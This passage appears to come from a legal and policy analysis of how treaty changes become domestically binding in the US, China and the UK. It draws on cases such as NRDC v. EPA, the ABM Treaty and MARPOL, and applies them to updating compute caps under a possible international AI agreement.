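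The court also said that treating the decisions as law would raise "serious constitutional questions", because Congress would either have delegated lawmaking to an international body or have allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges interpreted the statute to avoid those questions. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reported that the court's constitutional concern drew most of the early attention. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

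The ruling does not cover adjustments, because both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were something else. Three differences make an adjustment easier to enforce:

- It changes the Protocol itself. The article that bans methyl bromide is in its current form because of one.
- Congress defined the Protocol in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties".
- The Act also tells the EPA to speed up its own rules when the Protocol adopts a faster schedule, so American companies receive the change through a domestic regulation that they can challenge in court.

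But the constitutional worry applies at least as strongly to adjustments. They do change a treaty, without the president's signature or the Senate's approval, and foreign governments could in principle adopt one over American opposition. No court appears to have decided whether Congress may tie American law to such a vote. Congress has been inconsistent. In 1998 it told the EPA to follow the methyl bromide schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and to be no stricter, which seems to leave no room for later adjustments.

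In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, even though it bound the United States internationally. Congress would therefore probably need to pass a statute to make new caps under an AI treaty enforceable against developers. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court let a federal agency rely on a private company's calculations because the agency kept the final decision. By analogy, a statute that required an American agency to review and adopt each new compute cap would be legally safer than one that made the international cap binding automatically. The review would add months, and the agency could reject the cap.

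### The Senate and the missile treaty

The Senate has defended its role mostly through political conditions rather than lawsuits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Clinton administration wanted to recognise Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet successors under the treaty and to clarify which defences against shorter-range missiles were allowed. Many senators feared these changes would entrench limits they wanted to escape.

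Under a 1994 law, no agreement substantively modifying the ABM Treaty would bind the United States unless the president made it through the treaty power, which requires the Senate's approval. In May 1997, the Senate approved a change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe on the condition that the president submit to it any agreement adding parties to the ABM Treaty. President Clinton accepted the condition. American negotiators signed the agreements on successors and missile defences that September, but Clinton never sent them to the Senate and they never took effect.

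This episode shows that senators may treat a "clarification" as a major change if it affects military power. It does not settle what the president may accept under a procedure that the Senate has already approved, because it was not a ruling on what the Constitution requires and the ABM Treaty had no procedure that let its commission adopt binding amendments.

The Senate was much less strict about updates to the Chemical Weapons Convention. When it approved the convention in April 1997, weeks before the vote on conventional forces, it required the president to submit every formal amendment for its approval. For additions to the lists of chemicals, which bind the United States with no right to opt out, it asked only for prompt notice and a report on the likely effects. Senators could accept this partly because the United States had already decided to give up chemical weapons. They would probably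 see a cap on AI training as closer to missile defence than to chemical weapons.

### How China and the United Kingdom adopt changes

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the State Council, its cabinet, can approve many others. The body that approved an agreement generally also approves changes to it. The Standing Committee approved the Stockholm Convention's 2009 listings in August 2013, more than four years after the conference adopted them. Ministries handle other lists. The environment ministry and other departments publish the national list of ozone-depleting substances, and the industry ministry publishes the list of controlled chemicals.

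The Communist Party controls both the legislature and the ministries, so China's leaders give up little when an amendment bypasses the legislature. They have much more to lose if other countries can outvote China on an amendment. An American president faces a more serious domestic obstacle, because the other party may control the Senate. The two governments could therefore have very different problems carrying out the same treaty terms.

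In the United Kingdom, for example, Parliament can lawfully lose its say over changes to a treaty. Under a 2010 Act, ministers must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification by repeatedly voting against it. This procedure gives Parliament no way to block changes that take effect without ratification, such as adjustments and tacitly accepted amendments.

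British courts do not enforce a treaty unless domestic law gives effect to it, so Parliament could in theory still refuse to pass the legislation that a treaty change needs. But since 2015 ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an international text and automatically include its later amendments. A new MARPOL rule can become British law on the day it enters into force, with no further vote. This gives companies a single date to plan for, but it means legislators have to notice the change while diplomats are still negotiating it.

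### What the safeguards cost

A treaty can limit all three losses, but each safeguard makes updates slower or less uniform.

Parliaments could limit what a technical body may change. A restriction like New START's, which kept its commission from changing substantive obligations, would prevent the body from lowering a compute cap. Parliaments could instead approve a range in advance, for example any cap between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and the parties kept lowering the cap to match, they would use up this tenfold range in about 25 months (12 × log 10 / log 3). If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the range would last one year. Parliaments would keep real control, but they would often have to consider a new range.

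Scope limits also need someone to enforce them. In comments to the United Nations in the 1980s, Mexico objected to letting bodies consider amendments if some of their members were not parties to the treaty. A treaty could let a court or arbitrators decide whether a change is within scope, although the cap might no longer be useful by the time they ruled.

The right to opt out of an amendment protects a state from hostile majorities, and the United States used it to reject amendments to the International Health Regulations. The right can be hard to use in practice because, as Fitzmaurice notes, governments may come under considerable political pressure not to object. Opt-outs also leave a treaty's parties bound by different rules. If one of two rivals opted out of a lower AI cap, the other would have little reason to comply with that cap.

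A parliament can grant the power to accept changes for a fixed time, as the EU did when it gave the Commission a five-year power to change the AI Act's threshold. The time limit doesn't slow changes while the power lasts. Near the end, a government that dislikes the procedure can demand concessions in exchange for renewing the power. If the power expired before it was renewed, the cap would stay fixed while algorithms improved.

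**Legislative objection periods** give parliaments a say without requiring them to vote on every change, but they also delay updates. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap would become 1.7 times looser during the 180 days that Congress first required for computer export limits, 1.2 times looser during the later 60 days, and 2.5 times looser during MARPOL's ten months.

In the United States, such a period would also give Congress less control than it appears to. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive action by a vote of one house. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so blocking a cap the president supported would usually take two-thirds of both houses. Congress could keep more control by requiring its approval before the president accepts a change, but that would bring back much of the delay of ratification.

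Governments may also apply a change provisionally while their parliaments consider it. Klabbers warns that this can leave legislatures with little to decide, and notes that states applied the postwar General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for nearly half a century. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers investment in energy, allows provisional application only if it is consistent with a state's constitution and laws. In *Kardassopoulos v. Georgia*, arbitrators nevertheless read the clause as obliging a signatory to apply the whole treaty before it entered into force. An AI agreement that used provisional caps would need to specify which national laws could block them.

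**Withdrawal.** A state's last protection against a procedure that has gone wrong is to leave, but this ends its part in the whole agreement, not just in the disputed change. The state also stays bound during any notice period. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, without first asking the Senate, and the United States left in June 2002. A federal court dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House who argued that Congress had to agree. The right to withdraw protected American freedom of action but gave Congress no control over how the president used it.

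None of these safeguards deals well with dependence on experts. States can require a technical body to publish its methods, let national scientists repeat its calculations, and keep the right to reject its advice. But if the evidence consists of companies' secret training methods, the body cannot publish it, and most governments could not check the result themselves. They would have to trust the few states whose developers supplied the evidence.

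### American and Chinese positions on international authority

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Consistent with that position, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel the following February, even though the panel can only advise. The "joint guardrails" that Trump discussed with President Xi Jinping in November 2026 do not necessarily contradict the position, because a president can accept limits negotiated with one rival while refusing a body in which other states vote.

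China has been more favourable to international institutions. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported creating one within the UN framework, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. But China also called for respect for national sovereignty in the 2023 initiative, and it does not appear to have said that any such body could bind it by majority vote. Its emphasis on equal rights for countries of every size would be hard to reconcile with a council on which only China and the United States sat.
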